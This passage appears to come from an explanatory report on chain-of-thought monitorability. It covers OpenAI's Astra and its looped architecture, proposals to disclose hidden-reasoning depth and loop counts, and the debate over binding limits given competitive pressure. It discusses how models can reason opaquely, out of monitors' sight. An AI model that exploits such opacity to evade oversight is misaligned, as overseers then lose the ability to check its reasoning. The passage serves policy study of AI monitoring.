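In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report monitorability results in system cards and to consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, as did staff from Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer (TNW, 2026). Astra's system card reports such results, but it doesn't let outsiders judge how OpenAI weighed monitorability when it chose the architecture.

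Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, which would help with this. Sheffield and colleagues think it would be informative to know not only the maximum depth used in practice but also the greatest depth at which a model could easily run and still perform well. The second figure would address Greenblatt's concern about a model trained for many loops and deployed with few.

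draganover asks companies to publish how the perplexity of their base models relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has already done. This would cover a gap in the depth measure, since better pretraining can make a model need less written reasoning without adding a single layer.

Publishing a loop count reveals part of a commercially valuable design, and outsiders can't verify the number for a closed model. But secrecy leaves room for confused reporting. Pachocki said he wanted to stop such reporting from starting a "race into unmonitorability", in which rivals abandon their own restraint because they believe OpenAI has already done so. Publishing the depth of Astra and Sol would have addressed much of that reporting.

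Others favour a firm limit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the AI industry's few red lines. Hashim describes the view that no company should take any step that weakens monitoring for the sake of performance. A strict version of this rule would forbid far more than looping, because better pretraining also weakens monitoring. A cap on opaque serial depth would be easier to apply, but companies could still improve no-CoT capability below the cap, and the measure can penalize harmless operations, as it does with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

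A company that accepts limits when its competitors do not may also lose business. Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A company serving millions of requests would spend more and respond more slowly if it chose the smaller model, so it has little reason to do so unless its competitors do the same. Mowshowitz therefore argues that preventing a race may require binding rules.
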